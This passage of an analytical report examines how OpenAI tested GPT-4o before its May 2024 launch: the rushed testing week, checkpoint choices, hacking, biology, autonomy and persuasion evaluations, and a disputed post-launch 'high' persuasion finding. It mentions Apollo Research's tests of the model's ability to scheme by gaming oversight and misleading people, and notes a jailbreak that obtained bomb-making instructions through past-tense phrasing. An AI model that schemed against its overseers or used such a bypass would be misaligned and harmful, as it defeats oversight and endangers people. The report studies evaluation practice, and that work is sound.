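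Tests with human participants are harder to shorten. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed participants and then asked for their opinions again a week later, so the study had to take more than seven days. OpenAI didn't release voice in May, so this study didn't have to fit into the disputed week, but the text version did need a persuasion rating by then. OpenAI writes that it "updated the study methodology" for voice to measure whether the effects lasted, which implies that the text study had not measured this. The researchers may have improved their design between the two studies, or a one-week follow-up may never have been practical for the text version.

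A week also limits how hard testers can try to bring out a model's abilities, because writing better prompts, supplying better tools, and training the model further for the task all take time. Stein-Perlman thought the set-up of the hacking tests sounded good, but he couldn't tell from the card whether better prompts or tools would have raised GPT-4o's scores in persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI did some of this work for the biology trial, where it trained a research version of GPT-4o to answer dangerous questions without refusing. It didn't disclose how long it spent on such efforts or which saved version of the model it started from.

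### Testing a near-final version

Even one of OpenAI's critics, Zach Stein-Perlman, argued in response to the Post's article that a hurried final round of testing might not matter much if OpenAI had tested a recent version thoroughly. He wrote that a developer need not test the final model at all if it has tested a recent version and its tests leave a large enough safety buffer.

To illustrate the buffer with invented numbers, suppose a test gives scores from 0 to 100, a score of 60 marks high risk, and the last weeks of training can add at most 10 points. A recent version that scored 25 can't become high-risk by launch day, but one that scored 55 can.

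OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in three of the four categories, two levels below the rating that would have blocked its release. The margin was narrower for persuasion, which OpenAI rated borderline medium. A later internal analysis rated persuasion higher, but OpenAI called that analysis flawed. Persuasion tests also need human participants, so the category with the smallest margin was among the hardest to test quickly.

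Stein-Perlman did not think his argument excused OpenAI. He said Anthropic's policy relied on a buffer between tests, while OpenAI's framework was supposed to ensure safety by testing the final model. He later acknowledged that the framework might be ambiguous about this, and said the question mostly didn't matter for GPT-4o because OpenAI claimed to have evaluated the model itself. OpenAI can still use the earlier tests to argue that its final round only had to catch recent changes.

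Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the discussion that followed Stein-Perlman's argument, one participant preferred an unhurried test of a model 90% of the way through training to a hurried test of the final version. Another replied that the earlier version might have had only 80% of its pre-training and 70% of its post-training, and that the missing post-training could be significant.

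Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify people by their voices 83% of the time, and the deployed version did so 98% of the time. On questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as accent or intelligence, the share of appropriate responses rose from 60% to 84%. But these were deliberate changes to audio behaviour that made the model safer, so they don't show that late training made GPT-4o more capable of causing a catastrophe.

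OpenAI's later reasoning model, o1, is a closer test of the argument. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that OpenAI ran the Preparedness evaluations on a "near-final" checkpoint. The released model was better at following instructions and formatting its answers. OpenAI considered these improvements incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and decided that the earlier results still applied.

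Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He quoted an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, saying that the released o1 should be better than the checkpoint behind some of the published scores. Roon argued that Preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to measure its best performance. That is reasonable if the safety buffer is wide. Mowshowitz answered that such tests only show the least a model can do, while a safety decision depends on the most it can do.

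Better instruction-following can affect results in tests where a model has to use tools. METR, which also examined an earlier checkpoint of o1, estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused the tools it had been given. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model passes 30 of 100 tasks. At that rate, about 49 of its 70 failures would be spurious. If a small improvement in following instructions fixed half of those, the model would pass about 54 tasks with no new knowledge.

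OpenAI later adopted a compromise. According to its *o3-mini system card*, it did red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final version of the model, and ran every other evaluation on the final one. This approach does the slow work before the deadline and repeats the fast work afterwards. If OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4o, its claim that a week was enough would be much easier to accept, but it has never disclosed which tests it ran on which version.

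### What the fallback plan could protect against

The fallback plan works only if the final tests detect a dangerous model before the launch, because without that result nobody has a reason to switch versions.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 2% of the models companies are about to launch are dangerous, and that a company always switches to a safe earlier version when its tests find a problem.

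| Out of 10,000 models | Tests catch 90% of dangerous models | Tests catch 60% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 200 | 200 |
| Caught, so the earlier version launches | 180 | 120 |
| Missed, so the dangerous version launches | 20 (0.2% of all models) | 80 (0.8% of all models) |

The weaker tests let through four times as many dangerous models, although the fallback plan is the same in both columns. Leaving tests unfinished could weaken them this much. If a full round would catch 90% of dangerous models, but a third of those catches depend on results that aren't ready by launch day, the company would catch only 60% and miss 40% instead of 10%.

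The fallback plan only changes what happens after the testers find something. A company that had no such plan and postponed its launch after a bad result would miss the same 20 or 80 models. With the plan, OpenAI could respond to a bad result by launching a different version on 13 May instead of launching late, so the plan protected the launch date at least as much as it protected users.

Still, having a replacement ready was useful. Managers have a strong motive to dispute a bad result if it would cancel a launch. A ready replacement weakens that motive and lets testers act on a suspicion they haven't had time to confirm. Since nobody would move the launch date, this plan may have been the best arrangement the Preparedness team could get in April.

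Falling back to the earlier version would also have helped only if that version was safe. Two versions of one model share most of their training, so a danger that the final tests missed may well have been in the earlier version too, and similar tests would probably have missed it there as well. OpenAI has not disclosed which version it held ready, what risk levels that version had, or what would have counted as "alarming".

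Even if OpenAI was right to reject the higher persuasion rating, the rating came after the launch, too late to inform the choice of which version to release. The company could still have withdrawn GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, but withdrawing a product that people already use is a much harder decision than choosing a different version beforehand.

### Voice features and outside experts

OpenAI held back the voice feature even though many users had expected it immediately. By July, the company had postponed it until the autumn while safety tests continued, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, because during testing it found rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's own voice.

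Delaying voice shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a feature for safety, but it has little bearing on the disputed week, because the company released the text version anyway. OpenAI later rated the persuasion risk as medium for text and low for voice. It may not have known in May that text was riskier in this respect, and voice raised other concerns, such as fraud by impersonation, that the framework's four categories don't capture well.

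The outside experts' work has a similar limitation. They had far longer than a week, but their work continued until late June, after the launch, and OpenAI asked them to concentrate on audio risks, most of which weren't part of the May release. OpenAI's list of their topics includes bias, privacy, impersonation and scientific ability, but not hacking or self-replication. Red teamers also explore a model freely to find unexpected faults, while a Preparedness evaluation measures a known danger against a threshold.

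OpenAI can partly answer the charge that it cut corners. Its red teamers included experts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it designed the biology questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents. It also evaluated text and images separately and found no risks beyond those it had described for earlier GPT-4 models.

GPT-4o still had simple weaknesses after months of probing. The Decoder reported that by July 2024 people could get bomb-making instructions from it by phrasing a request in the past tense. Under the framework, this would not have changed the launch decision. OpenAI rated GPT-4o no higher than medium even without safeguards, so its rules would have allowed the release even if every safeguard had failed. The defence therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of those ratings, and staff said they had to rush the final tests behind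 them.

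## What the tests measured and when the results appeared

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. The card presented the evidence for the model's ratings, which were low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. Nearly everything outsiders know about the content of the Preparedness evaluations comes from the card.

### Hacking exercises

To rate cybersecurity, OpenAI used Capture the Flag exercises from hacking competitions. Contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which makes attempts easy to grade. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 exercises in attacking web applications, taking over remote machines, breaking codes, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools.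 It had ten attempts at each exercise, and in each attempt it could use tools up to 30 times, read the results, and correct its code.

GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school exercises, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It did better at the professional level, the hardest, than at the college level by only one or two exercises. One success rounds to 1% only if there were at least 67 professional exercises, and two only if there were at least 134. Three would require more exercises than the whole test contained.

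The model often started with a reasonable plan and fixed mistakes in its code, but then tended to stick with a plan that wasn't working, miss the key insight, or carry the plan out badly. Sometimes it printed files so large that they filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An attacker could prevent this with a simple tool that shortens files, so GPT-4o would probably have scored somewhat higher with better tools.

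The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that an exercise counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and that the attempts are independent. Then:

chance of solving the exercise in ten attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

If GPT-4o gets ten attempts at an exercise that it solves one time in ten, the exercise has a 65% chance of counting as solved. The chance falls to about 10% if the model solves it one time in a hundred. Ten attempts are therefore enough to find what GPT-4o can do fairly often, but not what it can do rarely, and an attacker may need only one success.

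OpenAI also tested GPT-4o working alone, although the framework's medium level concerns how much a model speeds up human hackers. The results are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o was far from high risk, but weaker evidence that it was low rather than medium. Either rating allowed release, so the difference could not have changed the launch decision.

Stein-Perlman wanted OpenAI to publish the exercises, or at least a small random sample, as Google DeepMind had done with its own. Without them, outsiders can't tell how hard the "high-school level" exercises were.

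### Biological threats

In the biology test, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or the research version trained not to refuse. The questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat: coming up with an idea, acquiring the material, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

OpenAI charted the pass rates and rated the risk low, but did not discuss the chart's pattern in the text. Stein-Perlman read the chart as showing that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users" on these tasks, a claim OpenAI had not made.

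If he is right, the low rating needs more explanation than OpenAI gave it. A low-risk model is supposed to add little to what people can do with existing resources, and the trial compared GPT-4o directly with the internet. OpenAI could argue that the improvement was real but too small to matter, or that answering written questions is very different from producing a weapon. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither can be checked without knowing how large an improvement would have counted as medium risk. OpenAI set its persuasion thresholds before the study but mentioned no preset threshold for biology.

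Stein-Perlman was also puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts. The questions may have rewarded skill at finding and writing up information more than laboratory experience. In that case, a boost on the questions would be less alarming, but a poor score would also be less reassuring. He also worried that most of the biological risk from near-future models would come from something quite different from a bigger boost to users like these, though he had no better test to suggest.

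OpenAI also ran automated tests, including one on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually pick up in the lab. GPT-4o scored 69%, based on its most common answer out of ten for each question. OpenAI gave no score for human experts or an earlier model alongside this result, so it is hard to say whether 69% is worrying.

A tester with experience of biosecurity red teaming wrote in the discussion of the card that the most dangerous answers always came from open-ended conversations in which the tester didn't hide any expertise, and that a fixed set of questions missed them. This objection applies more to the automated test than to the trial, where some of the people using GPT-4o were experts. But even people who know biology may not know how to get the most out of a model.

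### Acting without human direction

To rate model autonomy, OpenAI gave GPT-4o tasks that a model would have to complete to copy itself to other computers, improve itself, or acquire money or computing power. One task was to build a program that forwards requests to OpenAI's paid service, as a step in a fraud. Another was to get an open-source language model running on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, using an account it could access. Other tasks were simplified versions with hints or covered only one part of the job.

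GPT-4o completed none of the full tasks in 100 trials. It managed individual steps, such as creating login keys and connecting to a remote machine, but it spent much of its time trying to fix simple mistakes by trial and error, some of which came from facts it had made up.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a low success rate when there are more trials. If GPT-4o succeeded 3% of the time, it would fail all of 100 trials only about one time in 20, so its true success rate under these conditions was probably below 3%. This calculation is exact only if the trials were independent and equally hard, which they can't quite have been because they covered different tasks.

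OpenAI added four tests of whether GPT-4o could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer:

| Test | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| Coding questions from OpenAI's interviews for research jobs | 63% on the first try, 95% within 100 tries |
| Multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's interviews | 61%, counting the most common of 32 answers |
| SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software | 19% on the first try |
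| Machine learning engineering tasks from METR | 0 of 10 |

The model did well on short questions with definite answers and badly on work with many steps. This supports the low rating, because the model would need many steps to copy itself or improve its own code. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than the zero on the self-replication tasks, because a model that succeeded on a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time.

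OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), published on 13 August, five days after the date on the card, concluded that SWE-bench systematically underestimated what models could do. Each SWE-bench task gives a model a description of a software problem, and hidden automated checks decide whether its solution works. In one task, the checks accepted only a solution that produced a warning with a particular wording, although the description mentioned no warning. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for checks that might reject a correct answer. On a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original.

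OpenAI also noted how much the results depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. On a smaller version of the benchmark, the same GPT-4 model scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. A rating based on one week's tools could therefore become outdated even if the model did not change.

These findings matter to the dispute because software engineering is a key part of OpenAI's definition of medium autonomy risk. People found the flaws by reading the tasks one by one, which is slow and easy to skip when a launch date is close. But the flaws probably didn't lead OpenAI to the wrong decision. GPT-4o failed the self-replication tasks outright, and even if its SWE-bench score doubled, it would still fail two problems in three.

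Later measurements also suggest that GPT-4o had little autonomy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the longest tasks each model can handle, measured by how long they take a person. GPT-4o's figure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the highest on the list is 17 hours and 25 minutes. This comparison was not possible in May 2024, when GPT-4o was among the strongest models available, but it makes a serious error in the autonomy rating unlikely.

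### METR and Apollo Research

OpenAI described the two outside assessments as an additional layer of validation. METR turned GPT-4o into a simple agent by giving it basic tools and letting it act on its own, and set it long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use. It compared the results with those of people working under different time limits. In the PDF of the card, OpenAI reported that METR had found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the assessment to 7 August 2024, one day before the card, and states that METR accepts no payment for such work.

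Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which it defines as gaming the mechanisms people use to oversee an AI. Some of the 14 tasks were plain questions, such as what a character in a short story believes. In others, GPT-4o had to act on such knowledge, by misleading someone or noticing that it couldn't finish a job without modifying itself.

GPT-4o was strong at answering questions about other people's beliefs and moderately good at questions about itself, but weak whenever it had to apply this knowledge. Apollo concluded that catastrophic scheming was unlikely. That conclusion is less certain than it might seem, because Apollo tested the model with basic agents and made only a modest effort to bring out its abilities. But the gap between answering and acting fits what OpenAI found in its own autonomy tests.

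### Which results came before the launch

OpenAI did not say which of the published scores came from its final sweep before the launch and which from earlier rounds. Some of the card's other contents can be dated, at least roughly:

| Material in the card | Complete by 13 May? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biology and self-replication tests | Probably, in some version | OpenAI tested during training and before the launch |
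| SWE-bench score | Unclear | Two versions of the card name different sets of tasks |
| Study of the voice feature's persuasiveness | Unclear | OpenAI gave no date, and it released voice later |
| Red teaming by outside experts | No | It continued until late June |
| METR and Apollo assessments | No | Both followed the release of the text version |

The red teaming took place in four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 participants. These total 170, but OpenAI counted "more than 100" people in all, so some must have taken part more than once. The first group had single-turn spoken conversations with early checkpoints. The second worked with versions that had early safeguards and also accepted images. The third tested improved safeguards on models that could also produce images, and the fourth used the voice feature in the iPhone app.

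OpenAI didn't date the phases, but its launch announcement referred to more than 70 outside experts, and the first two phases can account for at most 40. If OpenAI counted the same kind of participant in May and August, the third phase must have started by 13 May. The total later grew to more than 100, so a good part of the red teaming described in August may have taken place after OpenAI released the text model to the public.

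The SWE-bench result is the hardest to assign a date to. OpenAI attributed the 19% score to "SWE-Bench" in the web version of the card, but to 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in the PDF. OpenAI had not yet announced SWE-bench Verified on the date printed on the PDF.

There are at least two possible explanations. Preparedness staff helped create SWE-bench Verified and could have used a draft before its release. For example, Tejal Patwardhan, whom the card lists as Preparedness lead, co-wrote the benchmark's announcement. Alternatively, OpenAI may have edited the PDF after 13 August and kept the old date.

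The scores don't show conclusively which set of tasks GPT-4o attempted. The 19% is close to the 16% that OpenAI reported for the original set, and well below the 33.2% for the new one. But OpenAI wrote that it had used the best public scaffolds "at the time", and an older scaffold could have produced a low score on the new tasks. The words "at the time" also suggest that the test took place some time before the card came out. If GPT-4o attempted the original tasks, the result could easily date from before the launch. A result on the new tasks is more likely to come from the summer, unless OpenAI already had a draft of them in May.

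The PDF and web versions of the card differ elsewhere too. In a blog post on the day of publication, Willison (2024) approved of OpenAI issuing the card in both formats. METR's assessment covers 86 tasks in the PDF and 77 on the web page, and METR's own figure is also 77. In a check of everyday harmful content, the model's spoken answers avoided unsafe material 93% of the time according to the PDF and 100% according to the web page. None of these differences changes a Preparedness rating, but someone evidently updated one version and not the other, so it is risky to treat the card as a fixed record of what OpenAI knew on a particular day.

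The card therefore does not record the week in May that staff complained about, and OpenAI gave no date or model version for most of the scores. It could easily have done so. In a footnote to the SWE-bench Verified announcement, OpenAI identified the version of GPT-4o that scored 33.2% as the one released on 13 May.

Readers could easily miss the distinction. Candid.Technology's *GPT-4o is ‘unlikely’ to cause catastrophe; gets ‘medium’ risk score*, for example, described the card as being about "pre-release safety work". The headline's claim that catastrophe is "unlikely" echoes Apollo's finding on scheming, which OpenAI did not have when it released the model.

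This limits what either side can prove with the card. OpenAI can use it to show that it ran serious tests and that GPT-4o was far from a high rating in three of the four categories, but not that the tests were complete on 13 May. Critics can't use a weakness in the published tests to show the effects of the rush, because the two may be unrelated.

### Three announcements in 87 days

OpenAI released its ratings in three steps. On launch day, it said in a single sentence that no rating was above medium. It later added a line to the launch page, dated 8 May, that rated the model medium overall. Archived copies of the page show that the line was missing on 24 July and present on 26 July. OpenAI published the rating for each category on 8 August.

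The July line added little information. If each of the four categories is rated either low or medium, there are 16 possible scorecards, and an overall rating of medium rules out only the one in which all four are low.

| Date | What OpenAI published | Scorecards still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Nothing above medium | 16 |
| 24–26 July | Medium overall | 15 |
| 8 August | A rating for each category | 1 |

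The framework required a scorecard with two ratings in each category, one before and one after safeguards, so neither of the first two announcements met the requirement. OpenAI could have met it in May with a table of eight ratings. The overall rating is defined as the highest category rating, so if OpenAI really had an overall rating on 8 May, it must have rated at least one category medium by then.

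Stein-Perlman suspected that the vague sentence at launch meant OpenAI hadn't decided between low and medium in some categories, though his complaint didn't depend on this. The persuasion result, which only just crossed into medium, makes the idea plausible. Alternatively, OpenAI may have preferred to publish everything together, or it may have given the scorecard little thought until outsiders asked about it. The July line appeared in the same month as the Washington Post's article and the senators' letter, which hints at the last explanation, but there is no direct evidence that either one prompted it.

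Even the August card falls slightly short of the framework's wording. OpenAI printed one rating for each category instead of separate ratings before and after safeguards, and it described the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation as applying before safeguards. Readers can still infer the ratings after safeguards. Safeguards shouldn't raise a risk, so the three low categories stay low. The July line put the overall level after safeguards at medium, and only persuasion can account for that.

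Under the White House pledge, OpenAI was to publish a fuller report on each significant release. The card provides most of the required information, in some detail, and covers bias, privacy and emotional reliance on the voice feature as well as catastrophic risks. The pledge has no deadline, so OpenAI did not break its terms by publishing in August. But OpenAI had claimed on launch day to be acting in line with the pledge, and the public then used the model for 12 weeks without the report needed to examine that claim.

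### Complaint and credit

Stein-Perlman followed these announcements more closely than any other critic named in accounts of the launch. In the weeks after the launch, he wrote that OpenAI deserved little credit under its own framework because it had not published its evaluations, a report on the results or a scorecard. He was also annoyed that OpenAI claimed to have evaluated GPT-4o "according to" a framework that contained no specific evaluations. He did not accept the harsher accusation by another participant in the discussion that OpenAI was being deliberately deceptive.

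When the July line appeared, he objected most to OpenAI's silence about what was missing. If the company had admitted that it was behind schedule and explained its plan, he wrote, "that would probably be fine". Instead, it was publicly taking credit for a framework it had only partly carried out. The complaint is fair and modest. A late scorecard does no direct harm if its ratings are right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company about tests they can't see when it won't acknowledge a small, visible lapse.

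When the system card came out, Stein-Perlman wrote "Yay OpenAI for publishing this" on 9 August and added a note to his earlier criticism saying that the company had now released the scorecard it had promised. The scorecard lacked only a row for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody had yet thought of, and he had never seen the point of including one. Another commenter called the card better than what various other companies had done. Stein-Perlman still found it rather thin on the Preparedness evaluations, which staff said they had been forced to rush.

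## The disputed persuasion rating

Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above low, and the only one in which insiders later described a result over the company's limit. According to press accounts from autumn 2024, testing after the launch suggested that GPT-4o might belong at "high", a level at which OpenAI's rules forbid release unless safeguards reduce the risk. OpenAI replied that the tests behind that result were flawed.

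### The four levels

In its framework, OpenAI defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through anything a model produces, from a fixed text to a live conversation. It included deception and social engineering (tricking people into handing over secrets or access). Strong persuasion, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, normally takes a lot of human effort. A model could produce persuasive content up to its own level at almost no cost, so OpenAI rated models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

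| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for drawing the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalists, campaigns and ordinary scammers, much like a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
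| High | Content as effective as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Researchers can test for the medium level fairly directly by showing one group a model's article and another a newspaper op-ed, then comparing how much each group's opinions shift. The high level has no such benchmark. OpenAI wrote that the model's effect must be "empirically comparable" to a change agent's, but it did not say who would count as one. A party leader, a famous preacher and the organiser of a mass protest might all qualify. Much of their influence comes from reputation, organisation and years of repetition, which a test of anonymous text can't measure.

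It is also unclear whether OpenAI meant the effect of each message or the total effect on a country. The total depends on reach:

opinions changed = people reached × share of them persuaded

Suppose a gifted speaker reaches a million people and persuades 10% of them, while a model reaches ten million and persuades 1%. Each changes 100,000 minds, although the model's messages are only a tenth as effective. The definition refers to the effectiveness of the content, which suggests comparing the two message by message. But OpenAI's stated reason for the threshold was the danger to elections, and a model less persuasive than the speaker could also pose that danger if it reached enough people.

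The framework's sample scorecard describes a hypothetical model whose political articles changed people's beliefs significantly more than human-written ones did. OpenAI rated that model medium before safeguards, so in this example, outperforming ordinary human writing was not enough for a high rating.

Later in 2024, OpenAI used a more practical test in the system card for its reasoning model o1. It rated o1 medium because the model's arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones but did not outperform "top human writers". That standard is easier to test, since a company can hire good writers, and probably easier for a model to meet, since few good writers change a country. OpenAI has not said whether it was already using this standard when it rated GPT-4o.

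### Articles and chatbots

For the text rating, OpenAI had GPT-4o write articles and act as a chatbot on selected political topics, then measured the effect on participants' opinions. It compared these effects with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI concluded that text "marginally crossed into medium risk".

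The three wins are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say what counted as a win. If GPT-4o only needed a higher average than the human article, a model exactly as persuasive as the professionals would win about six of twelve. It would win three or fewer only about 7% of the time, so three wins would suggest that GPT-4o was somewhat less persuasive.

OpenAI may instead have counted only statistically significant wins. If a model only as persuasive as the professionals had a one-in-twenty chance of such a win in each comparison, it would get three or more out of twelve only about 2% of the time. The result would then suggest that GPT-4o did beat the professionals on some topics. Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly right if they shared participants or topics.

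OpenAI compared the chatbots with written articles, although its definition of a medium rating mentions a conversation with an ordinary person. Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's particular objections. A person who could also do this might have been harder for the chatbots to outperform.

### The voice study

Outside red teamers had worried that false claims would be more convincing when spoken, especially if GPT-4o was instructed to sound emotional. OpenAI tested voice in a separate study of more than 3,800 participants and rated its persuasion risk low.

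OpenAI had participants either listen to an audio clip from GPT-4o or a human, or have a spoken conversation with one of them, and measured the effect on which party they would hypothetically prefer. It recruited them in US states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close race. GPT-4o's effect was 78% of the human effect for clips and 65% for conversations.

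A week later, OpenAI surveyed participants again and found effects close to zero, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. The negative figure means that opinion had moved slightly against the clips' message. After this survey, OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposite side to limit any lasting influence.

OpenAI did not publish margins of error or say how it divided the participants. If it split 3,800 people evenly into five groups (one for each combination of speaker and format, and one that heard nothing), each group would have 760 people. The margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would then be about five percentage points, which would make the follow-up results indistinguishable from zero.

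The ratios would be uncertain too. If a human clip shifted opinion by five points, 78% of that would be 3.9 points, and the 1.1-point gap would be well within the margin of error. OpenAI could have narrowed the margin by comparing each person's answers before and after, and it may have done so. But even with thousands of participants, it can be hard to tell which of two persuaders is more effective when neither has much effect.

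The lower rating for voice doesn't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive when it spoke. The text study measured opinions on political topics, while the voice study measured party preference, which may be harder to shift. The voice study also compared AI conversations with human conversations instead of articles.

All these results concern political opinion. OpenAI's sample scorecard also included hypothetical tests of whether a model could raise charitable donations, write a phishing email that fooled employees, or persuade staff to copy the model's files to a new location. The framework placed deception and social engineering in the persuasion category, but OpenAI reported no result on fraud or deception under GPT-4o's persuasion rating.

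### "Pre-registered" and "borderline"

OpenAI wrote that it based both ratings on "pre-registered thresholds". Researchers pre-register a study by writing down, before they see any data, what they will measure and how they will interpret it. This stops them from changing the threshold after seeing the result, which is especially useful when a company is testing a product it wants to release.

Preregistration usually works because outsiders can read the original plan and check its date. OpenAI didn't publish its thresholds in the system card or say where it had registered them, so outsiders must trust that it followed them. They can infer a little from the results: since OpenAI rated voice low, it evidently did not consider an effect 78% as large as a human clip's to be "comparable". The text threshold may have been different.

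"Borderline medium" means that GPT-4o was near the boundary with low risk, not high risk. The word "borderline" has no consequences under the framework, since OpenAI may release models rated either low or medium. The published study placed GPT-4o near the bottom of the medium band, so a later finding of "high" would have put it at the top of that band or above it.

### The finding after the launch

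The Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had put GPT-4o above OpenAI's limit for persuasion. In Fortune, Kahn and colleagues cited a source who said that a safety researcher had discovered the problem and told others at OpenAI that GPT-4o "might actually present a 'high' risk". The source appears to be the same person who described the safety teams' pleas to Murati.

OpenAI disputed Fortune's account but confirmed that some tests had produced higher ratings after the launch. The spokesperson told Kahn and colleagues that these ratings resulted from a methodological flaw in the tests and did not reflect GPT-4o's actual risk, but did not say what the flaw was.

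Several flaws in a study could make a model look more persuasive than it is. The human-written comparison articles might have been weak. Participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and reported a change of mind to please them. If the researchers ran many comparisons and looked mainly at the best results, luck alone could have produced a high score. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but each of these flaws would be visible in the study's design or data, and the company has shown neither.

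OpenAI also said hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, which gave it confidence in its assessment. That is reasonable evidence against an obvious disaster but weak evidence about persuasion. Someone who changes their vote after reading a message written with GPT-4o may never learn where the message came from, and has no reason to report it. Even a large effect on an election would be hard to separate from everything else that influences voters.

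Fortune reported that the discovery came after the launch but did not give a date. If the researcher raised the alarm before OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, OpenAI left out tests that had pointed to a higher rating than the card's borderline medium. Otherwise, the card accurately reflected what OpenAI knew at the time.

### If the rating was right

A researcher's warning doesn't change a model's rating unless OpenAI's leadership accepts it. OpenAI had used a high persuasion rating as its first example of how the procedure would work.

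In the example, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model is at high risk before safeguards, and the chair of the advisory group accepts the evidence. OpenAI then stops deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to medium. It also tightens security to keep foreign disinformation groups from stealing the model. OpenAI releases the model only after the team has continued testing it and an outside auditor, if the company can find a qualified one, has confirmed the lower rating.

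The example assumes that OpenAI discovers the risk before the launch, but millions of people were already using GPT-4o. OpenAI had promised that it would "not continue with deployment" of a high-risk model until safeguards were in place, and "continue" most naturally includes a model already on sale. If the advisory group had accepted the new rating, OpenAI would have had to add effective safeguards quickly or suspend GPT-4o.

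Safeguards against persuasion are difficult to design. A model can refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen without losing many legitimate users, but people constantly ask chatbots for persuasive writing, including job applications, advertisements and fundraising letters. OpenAI's July update rated GPT-4o medium overall both before and after safeguards, so the existing safeguards had not lowered its persuasion rating. They might not have lowered a high rating to medium either.

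The employees who told Seetharaman that they could have fixed the problem before release with more time evidently believed the problem was real. If they were right, OpenAI released a model that it should have held back under its own rules, and the shortened testing period is a likely reason.

### If the test was flawed

By OpenAI's account, GPT-4o met the standard for release, but the measurements look unreliable because tests of the same model in the same category produced ratings on both sides of the release threshold.

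This could easily happen if the levels are close together in practice. In a made-up example, a typical op-ed might shift opinion by four percentage points and a piece by one of the country's best writers by six. If "high" means beating the best writers, the medium band is only two points wide. Repeated studies with a margin of error of five points could then put the same model at low, medium or high.

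Errors can also make a model look less persuasive than it is. OpenAI examined the unwelcome result closely enough to find a flaw in it, but staff said they had no time before the launch to double-check the tests that supported the release. If the company examines high ratings more strictly than medium ones, it will tend to correct more of the errors that overstate a model's risk than of those that understate it.

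OpenAI may have checked both results equally well. Its emphasis on thresholds set in advance suggests it knew about this kind of bias. But setting a threshold early doesn't correct a bad comparison group or an unrepresentative sample.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be a repeat of the later test with the flaw removed. It would support OpenAI if the rating fell back to medium and the researcher if it stayed high. OpenAI has not said whether it ran such a test.

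| Evidence | What it would show | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Method and results of the later tests | How far above the limit GPT-4o scored, and against whom | No |
| Description of the flaw | Whether it could account for the higher rating | No |
| Repeat of the test without the flaw | Which rating holds up | No |
| The pre-registered thresholds | Where OpenAI had drawn the line for "high" | No |
| The Safety Advisory Group's reasoning | Who rejected the higher rating, and when | No |
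| The text and voice studies | Why OpenAI chose medium for text and low for voice | In summary only |

The later rating of o1 gives OpenAI some indirect support. For o1, OpenAI had models, including GPT-4o, write short political messages for social media, using approaches such as sarcasm, disparagement and logical argument, and compared the messages side by side. It rated o1 medium. Since o1 is newer and generally more capable, it would be a little surprising if GPT-4o had been a whole level more persuasive.

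But the company made that judgement itself, after the dispute had begun, and with a different kind of test. A side-by-side comparison can show which of two messages is rated more persuasive even if neither would change anyone's mind.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's medium rating is more likely to be right than the high one. GPT-4o did not beat professional writers overall in the only text study with published results, and Fortune's source said only that the model "might" be high. The case for "high" depends on tests whose results nobody outside OpenAI has seen. OpenAI could make a much firmer judgement possible by publishing the flaw.

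### OpenAI drops the category

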